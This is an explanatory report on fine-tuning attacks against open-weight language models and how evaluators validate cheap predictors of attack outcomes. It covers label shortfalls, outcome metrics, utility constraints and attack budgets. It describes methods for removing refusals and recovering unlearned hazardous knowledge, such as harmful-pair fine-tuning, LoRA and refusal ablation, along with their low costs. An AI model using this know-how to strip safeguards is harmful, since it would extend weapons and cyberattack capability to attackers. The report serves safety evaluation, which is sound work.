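# Testing cheap predictors of harmful fine-tunability against full fine-tuning attacks

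## Fine-tuning attacks, cheap predictors and the validation problem

Fine-tuning is the further training of an AI model on new material after its developer has finished the main training. Most of it is harmless. For example, a hospital may fine-tune a language model on its own forms, or a ministry may fine-tune one on a language that the developer neglected. But fine-tuning can also make a model explain how to make a weapon when it would previously have refused. A *fine-tuning attack* is further training of a released or accessible model to obtain harmful behaviour or capability from it.

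Developers who are about to publish a model have reason to ask how harmful a fine-tuning attack could make it. The direct way to find out is to run the strongest attack they can devise, which is slow and expensive. A *cheap predictor* is a measurement that estimates the result of a full attack and costs far less. To learn whether a predictor can be trusted, evaluators have to run full attacks on a number of models and compare the results with the predictions. But they can't be sure they have found the strongest attack, so the results they check a predictor against may be too low.

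### Weights and open release

Given some text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment. It does this using billions of numbers, called *weights* or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers, and the final values are stored in a file. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists 116.8 billion parameters for the larger of the two models and a file size of 60.8 GiB, which fits on a single 80 GB graphics processor. Newer releases can be much larger. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) presents a model with 975 billion parameters.

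A developer can keep a model's parameters, or weights, private and answer customers' requests from its own servers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download. People often call such models open source, but most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further and run it without the developer's content filters or monitoring.

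The developer of an open-weight model also cannot take back released copies if it has underestimated the danger. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of the closed model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month.

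### How fine-tuning changes a model

In supervised fine-tuning the trainer supplies pairs, each made of a prompt x and a response y that the model should learn to give. If y consists of the fragments y₁, y₂, …, yₙ, the procedure lowers the quantity

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)],

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each fragment given everything before it. The loss falls as the desired response becomes more probable. Training works through the pairs in small batches and changes the weights slightly after each batch (one *step*). It may go through the whole collection several times, and each pass is an *epoch*. An attacker's pairs simply join harmful requests to responses that fulfil them. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, for instance, trained for three epochs on 9,000 such pairs.

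Full fine-tuning changes every weight and needs a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, together they have 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent as many. LoRA attacks seem to be almost as effective as full fine-tuning. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models and scored harmful compliance from 0 to 1. Full fine-tuning reached 0.82 on average and LoRA reached 0.81.

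Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning needs no reference answers. The model generates attempts at a task. A program or another model grades them, and the update makes the better-graded attempts more probable. This method suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than writing one, such as producing code that runs.

### What an attack can achieve

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. The easiest attack is to remove these refusals, because the model already has the knowledge and only its response has to change. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which ten training examples were enough to remove GPT-3.5's refusals. A common test is StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with a grader that scores each reply from 0 to 1 for compliance, specificity and convincingness.

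Some developers also try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, which is called unlearning. An attacker may then fine-tune the model to recover the suppressed or removed knowledge, which is called *relearning*. The usual test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta that answered 70 per cent of the biology questions correctly before unlearning. The method they rated best lowered that score to 26 per cent, about what guessing among four options would give. Their best tampering attack raised it back to 66 per cent.

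The fine-tuning attacks ran for at most 16 steps, and a single step recovered more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. One step cannot teach a model much biology, so most of the knowledge had presumably stayed in the weights.

To teach a model something it never knew, an attacker has to find the material or build the exercises. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to raise the biology and hacking skills of gpt-oss, and assumed an attacker with a seven-figure dollar budget for computing alone. Developers can try to make attackers teach the model hazardous knowledge from scratch by filtering hazardous texts out of the original training data, and some models trained this way have withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues caution that thousands of steps may take only minutes and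 cost tens of dollars, and that it is unclear how much the need for training data would hold an attacker back.

A single attack can combine these aims, but anyone predicting its result has to treat them separately. A model that scores near chance on WMDP before the attack may lack the knowledge or merely fail to show it, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) points to fine-tuning attacks as the natural way to tell absent capabilities from suppressed ones. This is a problem for predictors that are meant to make such attacks unnecessary.

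An attack can also ruin the model, so evaluators measure its general ability before and after. One test they use is MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects, with more answer options per question. When Hossain and colleagues maximised harmful compliance with no regard for ability, full fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59 per cent to 18. A model in that state may comply readily, but its help is of little use. Hossain and colleagues therefore impose a *utility constraint*, the largest loss of general ability at which an attack still counts as successful.

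### Why developers want a shortcut

Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing of attacks computationally prohibitive, and the number of trials in TamperBench supports this. Hossain and colleagues ran a 40-trial search for each of nine kinds of attack, a total of 360 trials per model and 7,560 across 21 models. None of those models had more than about 8 billion parameters. For two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, the team reduced this to 30 trials and one or two kinds of attack. Inkling has more than ten times as many parameters as the 70-billion-parameter model.

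One round of testing is not enough. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers retest the affected components whenever the training data, post-training methods, architecture or the model's tools change materially. A developer choosing among ten candidate versions would need ten rounds of testing. In practice, few developers run even one. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it under fine-tuning attack before release. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes a fine-tuning study of Inkling's worst-case capabilities.

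A predictor that takes little compute could fill some of this gap. One kind uses only signals from the model before it is fine-tuned. For example, *From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a way to estimate before any training how often a tuned model will answer unsafely. The other kind uses a short or weak trial attack, and the evaluator infers from the result what a stronger attack would do.

### The target and the labels

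Let M be a model and s(M) the number that a predictor gives for it. The *attack budget* b is the data, compute and expertise that the test attacker may use. Write A(b) for the set of all attacks possible within b, a(M) for the model after attack a, H for the harmful score, U for general ability, and d for the largest relative loss of ability that the utility constraint permits. The predictor's target is then

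Y*(M,b) = max { H(a(M)) : a ∈ A(b) and U(a(M)) ≥ (1 − d) · U(M) }.

This is the highest harmfulness score that any attack within the budget can reach while reducing general ability by no more than the fraction d. TamperBench approximates this measure, using the StrongREJECT score for H, the MMLU-Pro score for U, 10 per cent for d, and 40 trials of each kind of attack in place of A(b).

That last substitution causes the difficulty. A(b) contains every dataset, learning rate and training length that the attacker could choose, and evaluators can try only a finite selection T from it. The *attack outcome* they record, which serves as the label for checking the predictor, is

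L(M,b) = max { H(a(M)) : a ∈ T and U(a(M)) ≥ (1 − d) · U(M) }.

Every attack in T also belongs to A(b), so L(M,b) ≤ Y*(M,b), and the label is a lower bound on the target. Call the shortfall g = Y* − L. It is zero or positive, and the predictor's real error splits into two parts:

s − Y* = (s − L) − g.

Evaluators can compute s − L. They cannot compute g, because that would require knowing Y*. A predictor that agrees with every label still understates the danger of each model by exactly g. (Strictly, the inequality holds for exact scores. Measured scores carry noise from the limited number of test questions, and the highest of 40 noisy scores is likely to be a lucky one, so a recorded label can overshoot a little.)

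Tse and colleagues seem to disagree, since they write that simulated tampering provides "tighter upper bounds" on worst-case behaviour. The answer depends largely on the attacker. Che and colleagues found that the better of a LoRA and a full fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best of five prompt-based attacks on 64 of 65 models. Fine-tuning results are therefore a cautious estimate of what an attacker limited to prompts could do, though this pattern isn't guaranteed to hold. An attacker who holds the weights can choose any attack in A(b), including those the evaluators never tried, so the results remain a lower bound on what that attacker could do.

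An invented example shows how far this can mislead. Four models have labels from a short attack, and evaluators want to choose between two predictors, P and Q. The danger threshold is 0.50. The last column holds the true target, which nobody would see in practice.

| Model | Label (short attack) | Predictor P | Predictor Q | True Y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
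| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

P matches the labels perfectly and clears all four models, but B and D can go well over the threshold. They are *missed hazards*, models that the predictor clears but that a *best-effort attack* would push over the threshold. A best-effort attack is the strongest the evaluators could find within the budget, with evidence that further search gains little. Q differs from the labels by 0.25 on average, and its warnings about B and D look like *false alarms*, flags on models that would stay under the threshold. Evaluators who trust the labels will therefore choose P, although its average error against Y* is 0.25 and Q's is 0.05.

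Model B closely resembles a model in the TamperBench results. Hossain and colleagues hardened Qwen3-8B with Booster, a defence that simulates a harmful training step and penalises the progress it makes. They tuned the defence against a weakened attack of at most 64 steps, with harmful examples making up 2 per cent of the data. The defended model scored only 0.07 on StrongREJECT under that attack, but at least 0.82 under a full-strength LoRA attack.

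The value of g varies widely between models, so evaluators can't correct their labels by adding a constant, and the labels may rank models in the wrong order. In the unlearning experiments of Che and colleagues, the prompt-based attacks alone fell short of the best tampering attack by 7 percentage points for one method and by 40 for another. Defences make g vary more, because researchers often design them against short simulated attacks, and a short test attack then makes the defended model look safer than it is.

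Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four models and trained each combination at three learning rates. In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release, with an average increase of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. The increase varied widely. One defence kept harmfulness low on one model at every checkpoint, and in several runs harmfulness rose only as general ability fell, so a utility constraint could exclude those results.

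## What outcome a predictor should be judged against

The label L(M,b) is the highest harmfulness score that the evaluators' attacks reached on model M within budget b. Evaluators could instead record how far the attack raised the score, how the model compares with another model after the same attack, or how quickly the model became dangerous. Models can rank differently on these outcomes, so a predictor may do well on one and badly on another. Evaluators also have to decide what the score should measure, since a model that agrees to help is dangerous only if its help works.

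### Four outcomes for two models

Let H(M) be the score of the untouched model M, and let R be a reference model, such as the most capable open-weight model already available. The table gives invented results for two models, J and K, with a danger threshold of 0.60.

| Outcome | Definition | J | K | Looks more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | L(M,b) | 0.70 | 0.65 | J |
| Gain over the untouched model | L(M,b) − H(M) | 0.25 | 0.60 | K |
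| Gain over a reference model | L(M,b) − L(R,b) | 0.04 | 0.25 | K |
| Steps to threshold | fewest steps that bring the score to 0.60 | 30 | 900 | J |

J complied with many harmful requests before anyone attacked it, scoring 0.45, so it was already close to its final score. K had better safety training and started at 0.05. J was also released later, when the best available alternative reached 0.66 after the same attack, while K's alternative reached only 0.40. Using one reference for both models would have subtracted the same number from each final score and left their ranking unchanged.

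The final score describes what the attacker ends up with. Gain over the untouched model shows how much danger the usual pre-release tests would miss, but it makes models that were already unsafe look safer than they are. Gain over a reference model estimates what a release adds to what attackers already have. It shrinks when someone publishes a better open-weight model, so it is hard to interpret without a date. The number of steps to threshold indicates how much work the attacker must do. For models that don't cross the threshold within the budget, evaluators know only that this number exceeds the budget.

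If the evaluators miss a stronger attack, the error also depends on the outcome. The final score and the gain over the untouched model come out too low by the shortfall g. Steps to threshold come out too high if the stronger attack would have crossed sooner. For the gain over a reference model, both models have a shortfall, and

recorded gain − true gain = g(R) − g(M).

This can be positive or negative. A team that has practised on R for a year and on M for a week will probably have a larger shortfall on M, so it will understate what the release adds.

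Evaluators can use any of the four options later if they save the untouched score, the reference score and the scores at intermediate steps. For a release decision with a fixed danger threshold, the final score should take priority, because the decision depends on whether an attack can push the model over that threshold, regardless of its starting score.

### Compliance and capability

A harmfulness score can rise because the model refuses less or because its answers get better. An attack can improve one and damage the other. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured both without having to grade weapons advice. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then used eight methods to get past the refusals. Their "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that is missing from the answers the model now gives:

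tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy after the attack) / baseline accuracy.

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9 per cent of the school problems. One attack, in which another model keeps rewriting the prompt, had a tax of 91 per cent, which cut accuracy to about 8 per cent. Across the attacks, how often the model answered did not clearly correlate with how much accuracy it lost. The tax may matter less for newer systems, because *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that it shrinks substantially as models become more capable.

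Fine-tuning largely preserved accuracy, but Nikolić and colleagues fine-tuned on correct answers from the same subject, which an attacker seeking weapons knowledge may not have.

### The Safety Gap Toolkit

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured compliance and knowledge on hazardous topics separately. They tested Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They asked each model 1,111 open-ended harmful questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and used the StrongREJECT grader to judge whether it complied. They measured knowledge with WMDP, taking the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's answer so that a refusal could not hide what it knew. They multiplied the two rates to estimate "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is the increase in this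 product over the original model when someone removes the safeguards.

The team removed safeguards in two ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. They also fine-tuned on 50 or 1,000 safe examples, to imitate a user who damages the safeguards by accident. The second was refusal ablation, which needs no training. It finds a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones and edits the weights to remove it. Ablation failed on the smallest Qwen model, and the team could not produce a good ablated version of the 405-billion-parameter Llama.

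The table shows the biology results for fine-tuning on the 51 harmful examples. The products and gains are calculated from the published rates, each rounded separately. The last column is a grader's rating of the model's answers to 100 harmless trivia questions.

| Model | Compliance, before → after | WMDP accuracy, before → after | Product, before → after | Gain | Trivia quality, before → after |
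|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.02 → 0.58 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.80 → 0.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.03 → 0.70 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 → 0.73 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.93 → 0.70 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.18 → 0.78 | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.97 → 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.03 → 0.80 | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.97 → 0.92 |
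| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.74 → 0.51 | 0.51 → 0.45 | 0.38 → 0.23 | −0.15 | 0.69 → 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.75 → 0.79 | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.50 → 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.87 → 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 → 0.98 | 0.75 → 0.75 | 0.32 → 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.93 → 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.20 → 0.95 | 0.81 → 0.82 | 0.16 → 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.95 → 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.21 → 0.92 | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.18 → 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.97 → 0.89 |

The safety gap broadly widens with scale, as Dombrowski and colleagues conclude, but the gain combines two effects. Larger models know more, which raises the score after the attack. In the Qwen family, larger models also refuse more before the attack, which lowers the initial score. The smallest Qwen models complied with about three quarters of the requests as released, so the attack had few refusals to remove. Among the Llama models, the gain dips at 70 billion parameters because that model already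 complied with 18 per cent of the requests. Llama-3.1-70B, an older model of the same size, already complied with 39 per cent and gained only 0.34, though it ended at almost the same product (0.66).

The invented reversal between J and K also occurs between two real models. Qwen2.5-1.5B ended at 0.53 after gaining 0.03, while Llama-3.2-1B ended at 0.33 after gaining 0.32. A predictor trained to forecast gains would rank the Llama model first, even though it is the less dangerous of the two.

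WMDP accuracy barely changed in nine of the ten models. For an attack this small, an evaluator can measure the knowledge half of the outcome on the original model and needs to predict only compliance. This would not hold for larger attacks that try to teach new material.

The product can be misleading because it combines averages from two different sets of questions. If a model complies with half of all requests and knows half of the answers, the product is 0.25, but the true share of correct, compliant answers could be anything from 0 to 0.5, depending on how often the model complies with the requests it can answer. Dombrowski and colleagues note that the product overestimates the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than benign ones. The fine-tuning results also do not show the worst case, since refusal ablation raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance to 0.98, against 0.73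 for fine-tuning, and left its trivia answers almost as good as before.

### The utility constraint and a model that has lost its abilities

The trivia column shows how much the utility constraint depends on the test of ability. The attack stays within the 10 per cent limit that Hossain and colleagues use on nine of the ten models when ability is measured by WMDP accuracy, but on four when it is measured by the quality of trivia answers.

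The constraint handles the simplest hard case well. Unrestricted full fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score to 18 per cent. The constraint requires a score above 53 per cent, so the evaluators discard that attack.

A model that was already broken before the attack is harder to judge. Hossain and colleagues tested two defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, that cut the MMLU-Pro scores of Llama-3-8B models from 38–46 per cent to 7–9 per cent, no better than guessing. One defended model produced degenerate text, such as the word "assistant" over and over. Malicious attacks still raised these models' average StrongREJECT scores to at least 0.70. If evaluators measure capability loss relative to the defended model, almost any attack satisfies the constraint, because the model has little ability left to lose. They should measure it relative to the undefended parent instead, so that an attack on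 a ruined model counts only if it also restores the lost ability.

Some of the apparent loss may come from the answer format. A published model hardened with a defence called TAR scored 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro, partly because it gave no answer letter in 22 per cent of its responses. A grader that read the full responses raised the score to 24 per cent, but the other defended models all scored 40 per cent or more.

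The constraint can also be too strict. An attacker who wants help with chemistry doesn't need the model to remember any law or history, and can use an undamaged copy for any request that copy doesn't refuse. Hossain and colleagues accept that a successful attack may not generally require preserved ability, and impose the constraint mainly to avoid overfitting to the harmfulness score. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by 10 per cent or more, scores on tests of instruction following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell by that much in 79 to 89 per cent of cases, so one test is a fair but imperfect stand-in for the rest. Relaxing the limit from 10 to 20 per cent raised harmfulness further, most visibly for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. Reporting results at several limits, and adding a test from the field the attacker cares about, makes it easier to see how much the constraint affects the outcome.

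### Correct or merely fluent

A model can keep its general abilities and still give wrong answers to harmful requests. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) trained eight open-weight models to do this as a defence. They were meant to behave normally as released, but to give fluent answers with a critical error once someone had removed their refusals. He then attacked the defended models and their undefended originals, mainly by refusal ablation. A GPT-4.1 grader checked three to seven critical elements in each answer and recorded a fatal flaw if the procedure would fail as written and a layperson would not know why.

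Seven of the eight models met the study's criteria. Between 51 and 90 per cent of their answers to held-out requests had a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than for the attacked originals.

StrongREJECT scores mostly did not distinguish defended models from undefended ones. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the defended model scored within 0.18 of the undefended one. Qwen3-14B scored 0.74 with the defence and 0.79 without. Yet among answers that scored at least 0.5, 98 per cent had a fatal flaw with the defence, compared with 38 per cent without. WMDP accuracy did not fall beyond noise in any model, so multiplying compliance by WMDP accuracy would make these models look highly dangerous. In a separate check, Russinovich falsified 24 high-scoring answers and regraded them with an expert-written rubric, and none lost credit.

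The problem also affects models that weren't trained to mislead. Among the undefended models, gpt-oss-20b scored higher on StrongREJECT (0.89) than Qwen3.5-27B (0.78), but 57 per cent of its well-scored answers had a fatal flaw, against 18 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B. A predictor that matched the StrongREJECT ranking would probably put these two models in the wrong order.

Wrong training data can have the same effect. Russinovich took an undefended Qwen3-14B whose refusals had already been removed and fine-tuned it on fluent but false answers. The share of critical elements it got right fell from 53 per cent to 16 per cent. Evaluators who fine-tune a model on poor answers may record high compliance but badly underestimate what a better-informed attacker could obtain.

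An error rate per answer still overstates the protection, because attackers can ask more than once. By combining 64 answers to each request, Russinovich reconstructed a fully usable procedure for 8.3 per cent of the tested requests on the defended Qwen3-14B and 62.5 per cent on the defended Qwen3.5-27B. Each figure is based on only 24 requests. The size of the main effect is also uncertain. A blinded expert confirmed 86 per cent of the grader's verdicts that an answer was fatally flawed, but also found fatal flaws in about 40 per cent of the answers the grader had passed. Correcting for this roughly halves the estimated effect of the defence, though it remains positive.

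### The dispute over proxy benchmarks

Even a correct answer from a model does not cause harm by itself, and evaluators disagree about how far a benchmark score can be used as a proxy for harm.

Evaluators rely on proxies for practical reasons. Validating a predictor requires outcomes for many models, and a multiple-choice test can easily be repeated thousands of times without anyone having to write or grade hazardous procedures. Dombrowski and colleagues would have preferred realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, but they knew of no such benchmark and thought publishing one could be a security risk. There is also evidence that people can use what the models know. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology benchmarks from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The exception was a long-form virology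 test, where novices scored 0.53 with the models and 0.58 without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The strongest evidence on the other side is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. The tasks modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless substitute. Although the models did well on biology benchmarks and their safety classifiers were off, 5.2 per cent of the participants with models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without.

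The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit but only weak evidence against a moderate one, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their pooled estimate is that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with models were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

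The dispute is about why the models helped so little. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not recognise wrong answers or ask the right follow-up questions, and that some skills are easier to learn by watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models had often given incorrect advice and that 2026 models advise more accurately. If wrong advice was the main obstacle, an improved written test could have predicted the result and newer models may help more, but no written test would have been enough if the obstacle was a lack of hands-on skill.

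To connect proxies with harm, researchers would need to run several models with different benchmark scores through the same harmless laboratory tasks. They could then check separately whether higher-scoring models give more accurate advice, whether accurate advice helps novices get further, and whether novices who get further go on to finish. Some of the models should be fine-tuned versions, since Hong and colleagues tested models only as their developers supplied them. The tasks would also have to be easy enough for a reasonable share of participants to complete, or the study would need many more people.

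Without such studies, a low benchmark score after a strong attack is more informative than a high one. A model that still can't pick the right answer from four options probably lacks the knowledge, if it can follow the answer format. A high score doesn't show that the model can explain a whole procedure correctly or that a novice could carry it out.

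## How much data, compute and expertise the test attacker gets

A low score after an attack is reassuring only if real attackers could not easily do much more than the evaluators did. Evaluators therefore need to report the data, compute and expertise used to produce every label L(M,b).

Evaluators can count data in examples or in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. If an attack goes through its training set more than once, they need both the number of distinct examples and the total number processed. Zloczower and colleagues made three passes over 9,000 distinct examples, for a total of 27,000. The source of the data also matters, because public examples cost almost nothing, while new ones written by a specialist can cost more than all the computing. Any documents that the attacker gives the model after training also count toward the data budget. In *Deep Ignorance*,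 O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models without texts on hazardous biology. These models could still answer questions on the subject when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, and no model in the study resisted fine-tuning combined with such passages.

Evaluators can report compute as training steps, GPU-hours or money spent. Expertise covers the attacker's skill, the available tools (including AI assistants), and the trials and working hours spent searching for an attack that works.

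An attacker can often trade data, compute and expertise against one another. Reinforcement learning, for example, takes more skill but less data, because the attacker doesn't have to collect harmful answers. *TokenBuncher* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which studies reinforcement-learning attacks and a defence against them, assumes an attacker who can choose among the algorithms and build or adapt a grader.

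### Why steps are a poor unit

Training steps are a common measure of an attack's size and are easy to read off the training settings, but one step may process a single example or more than a hundred. O'Brien and colleagues compiled the largest attacks in ten earlier studies that tried to recover biology knowledge from open-weight models. The ten first authors were Hu, Sheshadri, Fan, Che, Łucki, Qian, Deeb, Muhamed, Tamirisa and Qi. The last column below multiplies the steps by the batch size, the number of examples per step. The product is an upper limit on the examples processed, because a study's largest batch and longest run may come from different experiments.

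| Study | Distinct examples | Batch size | Steps | Steps × batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Fan and colleagues | 20 | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Qian and colleagues | 735 | 4 | 1,470 | 5,880 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
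| Muhamed and colleagues | 1,273 | 32 | 398 | 12,736 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

Four of the ten earlier studies ran their attacks for 20 steps or fewer. Łucki and colleagues ran six times as many steps as Tamirisa and colleagues, but by this count their attack processed about a twentieth as many examples.

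Examples also differ in length. Each step in the attack by O'Brien and colleagues processed at most 32,768 tokens, in 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens. Zloczower and colleagues used eight examples of up to 512 tokens per step, at most an eighth as many tokens. Computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the same steps need about ten times the computation on a model ten times as large.

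The kind of training also matters. Feng and colleagues compared the resources needed for earlier attacks, their own attacks, and instruction-tuning from scratch, which turns a raw model into an assistant without any safety training. The table shows some of their comparisons. All the processors listed are made by Nvidia, and the H200 is the fastest.

| Training | Steps | GPU-hours | Processor |
|---|---|---|---|
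| Earlier LoRA attack | 2,500 | 0.43 | A100 |
| Earlier full fine-tuning attack | 250 | 0.67 | H100 |
| Earlier full fine-tuning attack | 195 | 1.08 | A800 |
| Supervised attack on Qwen-7B | 500 | 1.50 | H200 |
| Reinforcement-learning attack on Qwen-7B | 100 | 1.67 | H200 |
| Supervised attack on Ministral-8B | 500 | 1.83 | H200 |
| Reinforcement-learning attack on Ministral-8B | 100 | 1.83 | H200 |
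| Instruction-tuning from scratch, Tulu 3 (8B) | not given | 500 | H100 |
| Instruction-tuning from scratch, Orca (13B) | not given | 2,560 | A100 |

The LoRA attack ran for 25 times as many steps as the reinforcement-learning attack on Qwen-7B but took about a quarter of the GPU time, even though its GPU was slower. A reinforcement-learning step takes longer because the model has to generate its own attempts first.

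GPU-hours are a better unit, although an A100 does less computation in an hour than an H200. Converting GPU-hours to dollars partly accounts for this difference. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the rental price of an H100 at $2.50 to $3 an hour, and *White-Box Attacks on the Best Open-Weight Model* gives $18 an hour for five H200s, or $3.60 each. At $3.60 per GPU-hour, each attack by Feng and colleagues cost less than $7. Rental prices change, so a budget in dollars should include the date and the number of GPU-hours.

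Feng and colleagues assume that attackers cannot afford to instruction-tune a model from scratch, which by their figures costs 270 to 1,400 times as much as their attacks. But the 500 H100-hours for Tulu 3 cost at most $1,500, so compute costs alone would not stop many attackers.

A budget measured in fine-tuning steps does not cover every attack. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports two ways to get past fine-tuning defences without any fine-tuning, and recommends testing them alongside fine-tuning attacks. An attacker with a budget of zero steps can therefore still attack the model.

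### Cost curves and changes of rank

A *cost curve* plots the attack outcome against the resources the attacker uses. The curves below are invented for two models, V and W, with a danger threshold of 0.50.

| GPU-hours spent | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model V | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Model W | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.74 |

V has weak refusals and modest knowledge, so a short attack extracts nearly all of that knowledge. W has more knowledge, but a defence slows the attack. Evaluators who stop at 4 GPU-hours will therefore block V and release W, even though a 64 GPU-hour attack would show that W is more dangerous. At $3 per GPU-hour, the longer attack costs $192 instead of $12, a difference that would matter to few attackers.

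No predictor that gives each model a single number can rank V and W correctly at both budgets. The ranking is wrong at 64 GPU-hours if s(V) is higher than s(W), and wrong at 4 if it is lower. Developers therefore have to state which budget a prediction is for, and evaluators have to test it against an attack of that size. With labels from several budgets, evaluators can also check whether the predictor follows the shape of the curve or matches it at only one point.

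Comparing curves takes some care. A larger budget includes every attack that a smaller one allows, so if b ≤ b′, then A(b) ⊆ A(b′) and

Y*(M,b) ≤ Y*(M,b′).

Although the true curve can never fall, the results within a single training run can, because the model may lose abilities during training. Evaluators should therefore plot the best result so far among the checkpoints that satisfy the utility constraint, since a real attacker would keep the best version.

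Checkpoints from one long run also underestimate what a short attack can do. Trainers usually raise the learning rate slowly at the start and lower it towards the end, on a schedule set by the run's planned length. A run planned for 100 steps could reach the full learning rate by step 10, while a run planned for 3,000 might still be below it at step 100. Evaluators need separate short runs to get the short-attack end of the curve right.

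O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning reversed the ranking of two defences in real models: data filtering and circuit-breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous text. Before fine-tuning, the circuit-broken models looked safer because they scored lower on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. But it took far more fine-tuning to undo the protection in the filtered models. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid circuit-breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

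### Six defences under longer training

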